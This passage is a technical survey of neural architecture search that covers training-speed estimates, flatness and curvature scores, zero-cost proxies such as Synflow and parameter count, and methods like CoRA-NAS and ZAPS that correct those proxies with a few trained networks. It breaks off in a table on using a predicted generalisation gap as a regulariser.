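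*Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures to choose from, which can number from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰. The search strategy picks candidates, for example by making small changes to the best ones so far. A scoring method then estimates how well each candidate would perform after full training, and the strategy uses the scores to pick the next candidates. The search repeats these steps until it runs out of time or compute.

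Many search spaces fix the overall layout of the network and vary only a small block of layers, called a cell, which the network repeats several times. One such space, NAS-Bench-201, has 15,625 architectures and comes with published training results for all of them, so researchers can test a search method by looking up accuracies. The DARTS space, named after a search method, has about 10¹⁸ architectures, far too many to train.

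The usual goal of a search is

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Training finds the weights $w^*(a)$ for each architecture $a$ in the search space $\mathcal{A}$, using only the training set. The search then compares the trained networks by their loss on the validation set.

### What a predicted gap could replace

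The training loss plus the predicted gap could replace the validation loss in this formula. Each network would still have to be trained, which takes far longer than evaluating it on a validation set. A predictor that needs fully trained networks would therefore save labelled data but hardly any time. To speed up the search, a score has to be available after a few epochs (passes over the training data).

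The predicted gap is also a poor score by itself, because the search is meant to find the network that performs best on new data. Suppose candidate A classifies 99% of its training images and 93% of new images correctly, while candidate B manages 85% and 82%. B has the smaller gap, at 3 points instead of 6, but it is 11 points less accurate on new images. Even with perfect gap predictions, the search would choose B unless it also took training accuracy into account.

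Real candidates can differ in the same way. *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (Ru, Schut and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three NAS-Bench-201 architectures trained on CIFAR-100. Their final training losses were 0.05, 0.31 and 0.69, and their validation accuracies were 70%, 67% and 64%. The most accurate network had the lowest training loss but the highest validation loss, because it was overconfident in its wrong predictions. It therefore had the largest generalisation gap in loss.

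### Searches overfit their validation data

In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) checked the selected networks on a separate test set to find out how much searches overfit their validation data. They used 208,537 architectures for CIFAR-100, with 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Instead of training every architecture, they trained one large network containing all of them and gave each candidate the corresponding weights.

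The comparison covered four strategies for finding networks that are accurate and need little computation. Random search picks architectures at random. Local search starts from a random architecture, tries every option for one block at a time, keeps the best and then starts again from another architecture. The other two are evolutionary algorithms, which combine parts of the best architectures found so far.

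The evolutionary algorithms were better at finding networks with high validation scores, but on the test set they fell behind local search between about 100 and 18,000 evaluations. After 100,000 evaluations, the three did not differ significantly. In a larger space of 104 billion architectures, the evolutionary algorithms' lead over local search also shrank on test data. The most accurate networks one of them found were less accurate than their validation scores suggested, although this experiment had only six runs per strategy.

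Den Ottelander and colleagues conclude that stronger search strategies overfit the validation set more. This changed which of the good strategies performed best, but random search was still the worst on the test set. Searching with validation data was still clearly worthwhile.

### Adding up the training losses

Ru and colleagues propose a score that needs no validation data and works early in training. They add up the training losses so far, on the theory that architectures that learn quickly also generalise well. If $\bar\ell_t$ is the average loss over the training batches in epoch $t$, the training speed estimate after $T$ epochs is

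$$\text{TSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t$$

The score is the area under the training loss curve, and a lower value is better. Training already computes these losses, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

The first few epochs can be unstable, so there are two variants that give more weight to recent ones. TSE-E counts only the last $E$ epochs, and TSE-EMA gradually reduces the weight of older epochs:

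$$\text{TSE-E} = \sum_{t=T-E+1}^{T} \bar\ell_t \qquad\qquad \text{TSE-EMA} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,T-t}\, \bar\ell_t$$

Suppose architecture A has losses of 2.3, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5 in its first four epochs, and B has 1.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The plain sum ranks B slightly ahead, at 4.7 compared with 4.9. TSE-E with $E = 1$ ranks A ahead because A has the lower loss in the last epoch.

In the researchers' tests, $E = 1$ consistently worked best, which makes TSE-E the average training loss in the latest epoch. For TSE-EMA they recommend $\gamma = 0.999$. Over ten epochs, this gives the first epoch 99% of the weight of the last, so the score is nearly the same as the plain sum.

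These scores are meant to rank the candidates by final test accuracy without estimating the gap, which avoids the problem in the two-candidate example.

### The link to marginal likelihood

The theoretical argument for these scores comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its possible weights, and updates it with each example. Its marginal likelihood is the probability it assigns to the whole training set, averaged over the prior. Statisticians often choose the model with the highest marginal likelihood.

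Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, connect this quantity to training speed. If $D_i$ is the $i$-th example and $D_{<i}$ are the examples before it, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of each example given the earlier ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(D_i \mid D_{<i})$$

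For example, one model might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the correct labels of three successive examples, while another assigns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The first model learns faster, and its marginal likelihood is 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the second. If the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of its probability, the losses add up to 1.02 for the first model and 1.56 for the second. A lower sum of losses therefore means a higher marginal likelihood.

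Each probability in the sum is an average over all the weights that are plausible given the earlier examples, which is hard to compute. One can instead draw a single set of weights $\theta_i$ from that distribution and measure its loss on the next example. Because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, this gives a lower bound:

$$\log P(D) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i \sim P(\theta \mid D_{<i})}\big[\log P(D_i \mid \theta_i)\big]$$

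The right-hand side is minus the expected sum of losses on each next example.

For some linear models, gradient descent can sample these weights. One starts from random weights, trains to convergence on the earlier examples and measures the loss on the next one. Lyle and colleagues extend this to infinitely wide neural networks, but only conjecture that something similar happens in ordinary networks trained on small batches. If the update from one batch also reduces the loss on other batches, the training loss falls quickly, and the network has presumably learned something general.

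The theory matches the practical scores only loosely. The sum above includes only losses on examples the model has not yet seen, but in ordinary training this is true only during the first epoch. The theory therefore does not explain why the latest epoch is the most informative. A simpler explanation is that, with identical training settings, architectures that fit the data better early on usually end up more accurate, as long as none has started to overfit.

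### How well training speed ranks architectures

Ru and colleagues compared each score's ranking with final test accuracy for networks from NAS-Bench-201, the DARTS space, two families of residual networks and a set of randomly wired networks. During the first half of training, TSE-E and TSE-EMA ranked the architectures better than validation accuracy at the same epoch in every search space. For the randomly wired networks, they compared 69 settings of the program that generates the wiring. After 10 of 250 epochs, TSE-EMA had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the settings' final average accuracy and identified the best setting.

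*How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*, a 2021 comparison of scoring methods, reproduced earlier results for such sums on NAS-Bench-201. After 100 epochs, the Spearman correlation was 0.963 for the plain sum and 0.932 for the version with only recent epochs, so using only recent epochs does not always give a better ranking.

Ranking architectures by TSE-EMA after 10 epochs also made searches faster. An evolutionary algorithm and Bayesian optimisation both found good NAS-Bench-201 architectures sooner with it than with validation accuracy after either 10 or 200 epochs. For random search, the advantage over validation accuracy after 10 epochs was slight.

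The researchers also tested candidates that took their weights from a shared network, as in the local-search study. They trained each candidate for another 100 batches before scoring it. The table shows Spearman correlations between these scores and the accuracy that the candidates reach when trained separately from scratch. RandNAS, FairNAS and MultiPaths are ways to train the shared network.

| Search space and shared training | Sum of training losses | Sum of validation losses | Validation accuracy |
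|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| NAS-Bench-201, FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-201, MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DARTS, RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The ten architectures with the best training-loss scores were on average 0.4 to 1.2 points more accurate than the ten with the highest validation accuracy. But in two of the four rows, summing validation losses over the same batches worked just as well. Much of the advantage in those cases must therefore come from combining many losses instead of relying on a single accuracy, rather than from using training data. Training losses still remove the need for a validation set.

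### When training speed stops working

The scores become less useful once the candidates start to overfit, because training losses close to zero no longer distinguish between them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, TSE-E's ranking became slightly worse after about 150 of 200 epochs. This did not happen on a harder dataset of small ImageNet pictures, where no architecture's training loss fell below 0.1.

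Ru and colleagues suggest fully training about ten architectures, noting the epoch at which the first one reaches a loss of 0.1, and stopping the scoring at 90% of that epoch. If the first one gets there at epoch 100, scoring would stop at epoch 90. They call validation accuracy at the end of training the gold standard and do not intend the score to replace it.

They also compare only networks with the same training settings and leave other comparisons to future work. The score could easily mislead someone choosing a dropout rate, for example, because dropout tends to raise the training loss even when it reduces the gap.

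### Scoring a sample of the search space

*RiPPLE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures training speed for only a few hundred architectures and predicts it for the rest. It chooses architectures spread widely over the search space, trains each for part of the normal schedule, and turns each training-loss curve into a single score, in some cases by extrapolating the curve to a later epoch. An ensemble of decision trees then learns to predict this score from a description of the architecture and several other scores that can be computed without training.

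On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, training 667 architectures for 38 of 200 epochs takes as many epochs as 127 full trainings. Using their early training losses to rank the other architectures gave a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with true accuracy. Fully training 150 architectures and using their actual accuracies gave 0.83. Actual accuracies worked better when both methods used the same number of architectures. With 1,563 architectures, they gave 0.91, compared with 0.86 for early training loss. Early training loss is thus a less accurate measure of each network, but it allows the search to sample many more networks with the same compute.

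The correlation varies between search spaces. It was 0.51 for language models with recurrent cells and about 0.68 for NAS-Bench-101, a space of some 423,000 image classifiers. On NAS-Bench-101 the method used TSE-EMA and, according to the paper's list of settings, as much training as 490 full training runs, although the intended limit for the comparison was 150.

The method also doesn't fully remove the need for held-out data. On NAS-Bench-201, the best of its five top-ranked architectures for CIFAR-10 had a test accuracy of 94.29%, close to the highest available, 94.37%. But someone using the method would need held-out images to tell which of the five that was. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not beat specialised searches at finding a single good architecture.

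*CoRA-NAS* (2026), by the same researchers, trains about 1,000 architectures for 5 to 30 epochs and extrapolates their validation accuracy instead of their training loss.

### Flatness as a search criterion

Sharpness is another possible way to score candidates. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GeNAS*, train a shared network, give each candidate its weights from there and add random noise to them. They measure the loss $L_i$ at several noise levels $\sigma_1 < \sigma_2 < \dots < \sigma_t$ and compute

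$$F = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \left| \frac{L_{i+1} - L_i}{\sigma_{i+1} - \sigma_i} \right| + \alpha \left| \frac{L_1}{\sigma_1} \right| \right)^{-1}$$

The sum measures how steeply the loss rises as noise increases, and a flat region gives a high score. The last term lowers the score of candidates whose loss is high even at the lowest noise level, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Without this last term, the score can favour a candidate that has learned almost nothing. Suppose the noise levels are 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02. A well-trained candidate might have losses of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8, and one that has learned almost nothing might have 2.2, 2.21 and 2.23. The slopes add up to 150 for the first and 3.25 for the second, so flatness alone would rank the second higher. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals become 350 and about 1,103, and the lower total gives the first candidate the higher score.

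Jeong and colleagues found the same problem in practice. On CIFAR-100, the least accurate NAS-Bench-201 architectures had the flattest loss surfaces. On CIFAR-10, flatness alone had a Kendall correlation of only 0.18 with true accuracy, and adding the loss term with $\alpha = 1$ raised it to 0.60. But with $\alpha = 16$, which gives the loss term much more weight, the correlation was still 0.58. Flatness therefore seems to add little predictive information beyond the loss on this benchmark.

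The score is also sensitive to the noise levels. On the small ImageNet pictures, levels of 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02 gave a correlation of 0.58, while 0.002, 0.02 and 0.04 gave 0.24. Choosing suitable levels for a new dataset could require networks with known accuracies.

Flatness looked better in a search of the DARTS space. The researchers searched on CIFAR-100, trained the selected architectures from scratch on ImageNet, and tested them on the standard images and on two datasets with a different distribution. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set made by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains especially confusing photographs. The "angle" in the table measures training speed by how far training turns the weight vector from its initial direction.

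| Search criterion | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 75.37% | 62.84% | 3.91% |
| Angle | 75.00% | 62.95% | 3.81% |
| Flatness with loss term | 76.05% | 63.38% | 5.65% |
| Angle and flatness | 75.72% | 63.32% | 4.37% |

Selecting by flatness gave the best architecture for all three test sets. That architecture beat the one selected by validation accuracy by 0.7 points on the standard images and 0.5 on ImageNet-V2, so on ImageNet-V2 it was more accurate but not more robust. The gain was larger on ImageNet-A, although every network got at least 94% of those photographs wrong. The table has only one figure per criterion, so it is hard to tell how much of these small differences is chance.

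All the losses in this score come from validation data. For the CIFAR searches, the researchers set aside half of the training images as the validation set. The method uses sharpness to get more information from that set, and does not show that a search can do without one.

### Curvature in differentiable searches

DARTS, the search method behind the DARTS space, avoids training candidates separately by optimising the choice of architecture as a set of numbers alongside the network's weights. Each connection starts as a weighted mixture of all possible operations, such as a convolution, pooling or a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged. Gradient descent alternates between adjusting the ordinary weights to reduce the training loss and adjusting the mixture weights to reduce the validation loss. DARTS then keeps the operations with the largest mixture weights.

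Differentiable architecture search (DARTS) often chooses poor architectures. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) ran DARTS on 12 combinations of dataset and search space and found that it tended to choose mostly skip connections. One search space included an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS selected it for five of eight connections.

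Validation error does not reveal the problem, because the search optimises performance on that same validation set. In a space of 81 architectures, DARTS came close to the best one but moved to worse ones after about 40 epochs, while the validation error of the mixture stayed low.

The curvature of the validation loss was a better warning sign. Zela and colleagues measured it using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the mixture weights, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Across 24 architectures from one search space, this eigenvalue had a Pearson correlation of 0.867 with test error. One likely reason is the final step of the search. If a connection is 55% convolution and 45% skip connection, keeping only the convolution changes the mixture a lot, which can greatly increase the loss where it curves steeply. In the experiments, searches with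 low curvature never lost much accuracy at this step.

The researchers used this to decide when to stop the search. They averaged the eigenvalue over five epochs. If the average had grown by more than a third over the previous five epochs, for example from 0.3 to above 0.4, they stopped and kept the architecture from five epochs earlier. This lowered the average test error in all 12 cases. For the four search spaces on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 4.1–7.0% to 3.1–4.2%.

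The warning sign is less reliable for other versions of DARTS. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) adds random noise during the search. The eigenvalues still grew, but the resulting architectures were as good as or better than those from methods designed to keep curvature low. In one set of three runs, eigenvalues of 0.13, 0.27 and 0.43 corresponded to test accuracies of 97.30%, 97.39% and 97.37%. High curvature can therefore signal that standard DARTS is failing, but it doesn't show that an architecture is bad. Measuring curvature this way also requires validation data, as does the flatness score in GeNAS. Ru and colleagues replaced the validation loss in DARTS with their sum of training losses, which reduced the drift towards skip connections on NAS-Bench-201 without using validation data.

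*Architecture-Aware Minimization (A$^2$M)* (2025) studies flatness between architectures by comparing neighbours, which differ in only a few operations. Accurate architectures tend to have neighbours that are about as accurate, while the neighbours of poor and mediocre ones vary more in accuracy. This pattern could help decide where to search next, but measuring it requires the accuracies of many trained networks.

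## Ranking architectures before any training

Partly training a few hundred candidates can still take as much computation as a hundred full training runs. A zero-cost proxy scores an untrained architecture in seconds, using its random initial weights and at most a few batches of data. The untrained network's predictions are no better than chance, but its structure already determines how many weights it has, how differently it responds to different inputs and how well gradients pass through it, and any of these might indicate how accurate it will be after training.

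An untrained network does equally badly on training data and new data, so it has almost no generalisation gap. Zero-cost proxies instead rank architectures by their expected accuracy after training, which is what a search needs.

### Activation patterns

*Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2020) measures how differently an untrained network treats different images. Each image gets a binary code, with a 1 for every ReLU it activates and a 0 for every ReLU it doesn't. If two images have the same code, the network applies the same linear function to both, and Mellor and colleagues argue that this makes them hard for the network to tell apart.

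They take a batch of images with codes $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and build a matrix that records how many units agree for each pair. The score is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant:

$$(K_H)_{ij} = N_A - d_H(c_i, c_j), \qquad s = \log |K_H|$$

Here $N_A$ is the number of ReLUs, and $d_H$ is the number of positions in which two codes differ. With four ReLUs and two images whose codes differ in one position, the diagonal entries are 4 and the others are 3, so the determinant is 16 − 9 = 7. If the codes differ in three positions, the determinant is 16 − 1 = 15. If they are identical, it is zero, which is the worst possible result.

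The score mainly reflects expressive capacity, or how complicated a function the network can represent. It uses no labels, and replacing the images with random noise barely changed the overall pattern of scores. A network that easily separates every pair of images should also fit random labels more easily, so a high score does not indicate a small generalisation gap.

In NAS-Bench-201, the score had a Kendall correlation of 0.57 with trained accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CIFAR-100. The correlation was lower in NAS-Bench-101 (0.29) and in a search space based on the AmoebaNet architecture (0.22).

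### Synflow

Synflow comes from research on pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, wanted to prune untrained networks without accidentally deleting a whole layer, which would make training impossible. They score each weight $\theta$ by

$$S(\theta) = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\,\theta$$

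To get $R$, one replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of ones and adds up the outputs. The path norm is calculated the same way, but with squares instead of absolute values. A weight's score is therefore the sum, over all paths through it, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. The architecture's score is the total over all its weights.

The small network from the path norm example has weights of 1 and 2 into its hidden units and 3 and 4 out of them. Its paths have products of 3 and 8, so $R$ is 11. Each weight lies on one path, so its score is that path's product, and the four scores of 3, 8, 3 and 8 add up to 22. Tanaka and colleagues prove that every layer's scores have the same total, so in a simple network without biases Synflow equals $R$ times the number of layers. Wider layers add paths, which tends to increase $R$.

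Tanaka and colleagues designed the SynFlow score, which uses no images or labels, to keep pruned networks trainable. When researchers use it to compare whole networks, however, it mostly reflects the architectures' capacity.

### The tangent kernel and linear regions

Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, measure trainability and expressive capacity separately. Their method, TE-NAS, assesses trainability with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. If $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs for image $x$ with respect to all the weights, the kernel is

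$$\Theta(x, x') = J(x)\,J(x')^{T}$$

In very wide networks, the training error splits into components that shrink independently. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the component belonging to eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ has shrunk to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of its initial size. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is much larger than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. At this limit, the slowest component shrinks like $e^{-2t/\kappa}$, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. This component takes 50 steps to fall to 37% of its initial size when $\kappa$ is 100, and 5,000 steps when $\kappa$ is 10,000.

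Chen and colleagues measure capacity by counting linear regions, the pieces of the input space within which the same ReLUs are active. In NAS-Bench-201, the region count had a Kendall correlation of 0.50 with accuracy, and the condition number had a correlation of −0.42. The region count favours architectures with 1×1 convolutions, while the condition number favours skip connections. TE-NAS ranks candidates by each measure and adds the two ranks.

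TE-NAS starts its search from a network that contains every option and repeatedly removes one option from each connection. A NAS-Bench-201 cell has six connections with five options each, so the search assesses about 30 options rather than 15,625 complete architectures. The search took half an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-10, and four hours for ImageNet in the DARTS space.

### Few links to generalisation

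None of these scores uses labels, so they cannot distinguish true labels from random ones and cannot predict the gap of any one architecture.

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) reviews the few theoretical results that connect zero-cost proxies to generalisation. One result bounds the generalisation gap by a term proportional to $\kappa/M$, where $M$ can be any of three gradient-based proxies. These are the size of the gradient; SNIP, which estimates how much removing each weight would change the loss; and GraSP, which estimates how removing each weight would affect the gradient.

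These proxies rank architectures rather poorly. *CoRA-NAS* compared many scores on NAS-Bench-201 and reported Spearman correlations with accuracy of 0.47, 0.59 and 0.46, while simply counting parameters (weights and biases) gave 0.72.

### Thirteen proxies on 28 tasks

Krishnakumar and colleagues computed 13 scores for about 45,000 architectures on 28 combinations of search space and task. The scores included parameter count and FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations needed to process an input. Mellor's score and FLOPs had the highest rank correlations overall. SNIP and GraSP did well in NAS-Bench-201, but parameter count and FLOPs beat them on average elsewhere. On some tasks, such as estimating the layout of a room, every score did poorly.

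The researchers also measured how strongly the scores depend on simple features of an architecture. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how close a relationship is to a straight line and are not directly comparable with rank correlations. The last two columns are for the number of convolutions in a cell minus the number of pooling operations.

| Score | Parameters, NAS-Bench-101 | Parameters, DARTS space | Convolutions, NAS-Bench-201 | Convolutions, DARTS space |
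|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellor's score | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Synflow | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Weight norm | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| SNIP | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| GraSP | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| True accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

In the DARTS space, Mellor's score is almost equivalent to a parameter count, although it is derived quite differently. It also strongly favours convolutions there, but not in NAS-Bench-201.

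To reduce such a bias, Krishnakumar and colleagues divide the score $f(a)$ of an architecture $a$ by the feature $b(a)$ plus a constant:

$$f'(a) = \frac{f(a)}{b(a) + C}$$

If the feature is cell size and $C$ is 0, the score of a cell with six operations is divided by twice as much as the score of a cell with three. If $C$ is 1,000, the correction almost disappears.

Removing a bias completely usually made the ranking worse. Synflow had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on CIFAR-100 in NAS-Bench-201. Removing its preference for large cells lowered this to 0.64, but reducing the preference to the level found in true accuracy raised it to 0.71. For Mellor's score in the DARTS space, removing the preference for convolutions lowered the correlation from 0.49 to 0.03, and no value of $C$ raised it above 0.49. A bias can be useful because accurate networks often have more convolutions. Choosing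 the right amount of correction requires knowing the accuracies of trained networks, or at least how accuracy depends on the feature.

### Counting parameters

Parameter count is a hard baseline for zero-cost proxies to beat, even though it requires no data, gradients or theory. Ranking by parameter count favours larger networks, which conflicts with classical theory, where parameter count is a measure of complexity and larger networks are predicted to have larger generalisation gaps.

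Parameter count is a crude baseline on NAS-Bench-201. The five options for each connection in a cell are a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection and no connection. Only the convolutions have parameters, so the parameter count depends only on how many there are of each kind, and the 15,625 architectures have at most 28 different counts. Two cells with the same convolutions in different places have the same count, even if one of them has no route from input to output. Parameter count still has a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy, because networks with more convolutions are usually more accurate.

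Parameter count works even better in the NATS-Bench size space, where all 32,768 networks have the same wiring and differ only in the widths of their layers. In NAS-Bench-101, where the wiring varies a great deal, it does much worse. A proxy that mostly counts parameters can therefore look excellent in one study and poor in the next. *CoRA-NAS* compares many scores across four search spaces by their Spearman correlation with accuracy:

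| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench size space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Synflow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Mellor's score | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| TE-NAS | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| SWAP | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoRA-NAS, proxies only | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
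| CoRA-NAS, corrected by early training | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SWAP records which images in a batch activate each unit and counts the distinct patterns. The table uses a version adjusted for network size. The search method *DIFFNAS* (October 2026) still relies on SWAP. ZiCo compares the size of gradients with how much they vary, and AZ-NAS combines four measures.

The researchers computed most of the scores in three of the four spaces themselves, under one protocol. In the fourth, TransNAS-Bench-101, which covers varied vision tasks, many values, including the one for parameter count, come from Krishnakumar and colleagues. When the researchers recomputed the scores for one of its tasks under a single protocol, parameter count reached 0.46, AZ-NAS 0.63 and CoRA-NAS's proxies 0.69.

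*CoRA-NAS* states that no single proxy robustly beats parameter count both in search spaces that vary the structure and in those that vary the size. In its own table, ZiCo beats parameter count in all four columns, though by only 0.02 in the size space.

### InTrain's single score

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InTrain*, propose a new single proxy that combines capacity and trainability. For capacity, they measure how evenly the activations of each layer vary in different directions. If the variances along the layer's principal directions are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the participation ratio is

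$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, whereas variation in a single direction gives 1. For trainability, they divide the standard deviation of each group of weights' gradients by the largest gradient in the group, and add up the results to get $o$. With $L$ layers, the full score is

$$I = \frac{(1+o)\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log \mathrm{PR}_\ell}{\log(L+1)}$$

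InTrain uses random noise as inputs and random labels, so it requires no real data. Both sums grow as a network gets deeper. If all layers contributed equally, going from 10 layers to 20 would nearly quadruple the numerator but raise the denominator by only 27%, so the score may still reward size to some extent.

In NAS-Bench-101, InTrain had a Kendall correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for parameter count and 0.44 for FLOPs. On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, its Spearman correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for FLOPs. Parameter count and FLOPs rank architectures almost identically there. *CoRA-NAS* reported a correlation of 0.75 for FLOPs on the same benchmark. This 0.05 difference between protocols is nearly as large as InTrain's 0.06 lead over FLOPs, so results from different papers are a poor basis for ranking proxies.

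Many practical searches limit the number of FLOPs, so a proxy gains less by choosing bigger networks. With a limit of about 450 million FLOPs, a search using InTrain found a network with 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.6% for AZ-NAS and 78.1% for ZiCo. The comparison doesn't include a random network or the network with the most parameters under that limit, so it is unclear how much the proxies contributed.

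### Correcting the proxies with trained networks

A proxy can correlate well with accuracy over a whole search space and still rank the best architectures poorly, and those are the ones a search is meant to find. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) ranked all of NAS-Bench-201 by each of 13 proxies. Mellor's score had the highest Spearman correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 0.78, but none of its top 200 architectures was among the true top 100, while Synflow's top 200 contained 22 of them. Combining all 13 proxies by multiplying their ranks also found none, because many proxies are closely related and make the same errors.

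ZAPS uses the proxies to decide which architectures to train. It first trains 50, half from a region that the proxies rank highly and half from across the space. An ensemble of decision trees then learns to predict accuracy from the proxies' rankings and a description of each cell. ZAPS trains 75 architectures whose predicted accuracy is high or uncertain, updates the ensemble and trains another 75.

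With these 200 evaluations, ZAPS found on average 52 of the top 100 architectures for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 for the best conventional search and 1 for random search. The ensemble found 31 without the proxies and 48 without the cell descriptions. The proxies are clearly useful when real accuracies are used to interpret them.

The advantage is smaller for someone who wants just one good network. The best architecture ZAPS found was typically within 0.05% of the optimum, but training the 200 architectures Synflow ranked highest found one at least as good. Touayouch and colleagues didn't test a search that trains the 200 architectures with the most parameters. They also used true accuracies from the whole space to choose the initial set of proxies, although a set chosen on CIFAR-10 worked nearly as well on CIFAR-100.

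CoRA-NAS uses its budget for many short training runs. It first averages the rankings from five proxies, including parameter count and Synflow, on a logarithmic scale. It drops any proxy whose ranking clearly conflicts with the others, which happened only in NAS-Bench-101. It then trains a sample of architectures briefly and compares their early validation accuracy with their rank. If the proxies place an architecture at the 40th percentile but its early accuracy places it at the 80th, the correction is 40 points. An ensemble of trees predicts the corrections for untrained architectures from their structure and proxy scores, and CoRA-NAS adds half the predicted correction to each rank.

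The correction works because the proxies' errors follow patterns. A proxy that underrates skip connections will underrate many architectures that contain them, so training a few of these can improve the ranking of the rest. In the size space, the correlation was 0.75 before the correction, lower than that of parameter count, and 0.89 after it. *CoRA-NAS* reports that the correction takes about 1% of the compute needed to train the entire search space, which in NAS-Bench-201 is equivalent to 150 full training runs.

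The method does much worse on recurrent language models, where its correlation is only about 0.3. Validation loss after eight epochs has a correlation of about 0.92 for these models, so the early results are informative, but the description of the architectures is too crude to extend those results to untrained architectures.

### Choosing a network without held-out data

*CoRA-NAS* also compares the networks that different scores select from 3,000 random NAS-Bench-201 candidates. The table gives their average test accuracy over five such samples.

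| Selection by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 93.71% | 70.73% | 42.80% |
| SWAP | 93.71% | 70.73% | 42.80% |
| ZiCo | 93.71% | 70.73% | 42.80% |
| CoRA-NAS, proxies only | 93.52% | 71.09% | 44.24% |
| CoRA-NAS, corrected by early training | 94.24% | 73.32% | 46.28% |
| Best available | 94.33% | 73.37% | 47.25% |

SWAP and ZiCo match parameter count exactly on all three datasets, so they almost certainly selected the same networks. SWAP's much higher rank correlation made no difference to the final choice.

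On CIFAR-10, choosing the network with the most parameters loses only about 0.6 points of accuracy, so a search without held-out data can do reasonably well. On the two harder datasets, the same choice loses 2.6 and 4.5 points, and combining five proxies recovers only part of the lost accuracy. The correction recovers most of it but uses validation accuracy. Training losses might work in place of validation accuracy, since RiPPLE used them to rank NAS-Bench-201 architectures well with a similar amount of training.

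Checking whether the proxies suit a new search space is harder without held-out data. Proxies can agree and still be unsuitable. In the size space, CoRA-NAS found no contradiction among its five proxies and kept them all, but their combined ranking was worse than ranking by parameter count alone.

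## Adding an estimate of the gap to the training loss

A search uses its scores to choose between networks. A regulariser affects the weights themselves, at every step of training. The argument for using a predicted generalisation gap in this way starts from the definition of the gap, which implies that

$$L_D(f) = L_S(f) + g(f, S, D)$$

Adding the exact gap to the training loss would make training minimise the true loss directly. Streeter (2019), in *Learning Optimal Linear Regularizers*, therefore calls the gap an optimal regulariser by definition. Nobody can compute the gap exactly, so we need to know how good an estimate has to be.

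### How accurate the estimate has to be

An estimate that is accurate for most networks can still be a bad regulariser, because training looks for the network with the lowest total. In this example, the predicted gap is almost right for networks A and B but much too low for C:

| Network | Training loss | True gap | True loss | Predicted gap | Training loss plus predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
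| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

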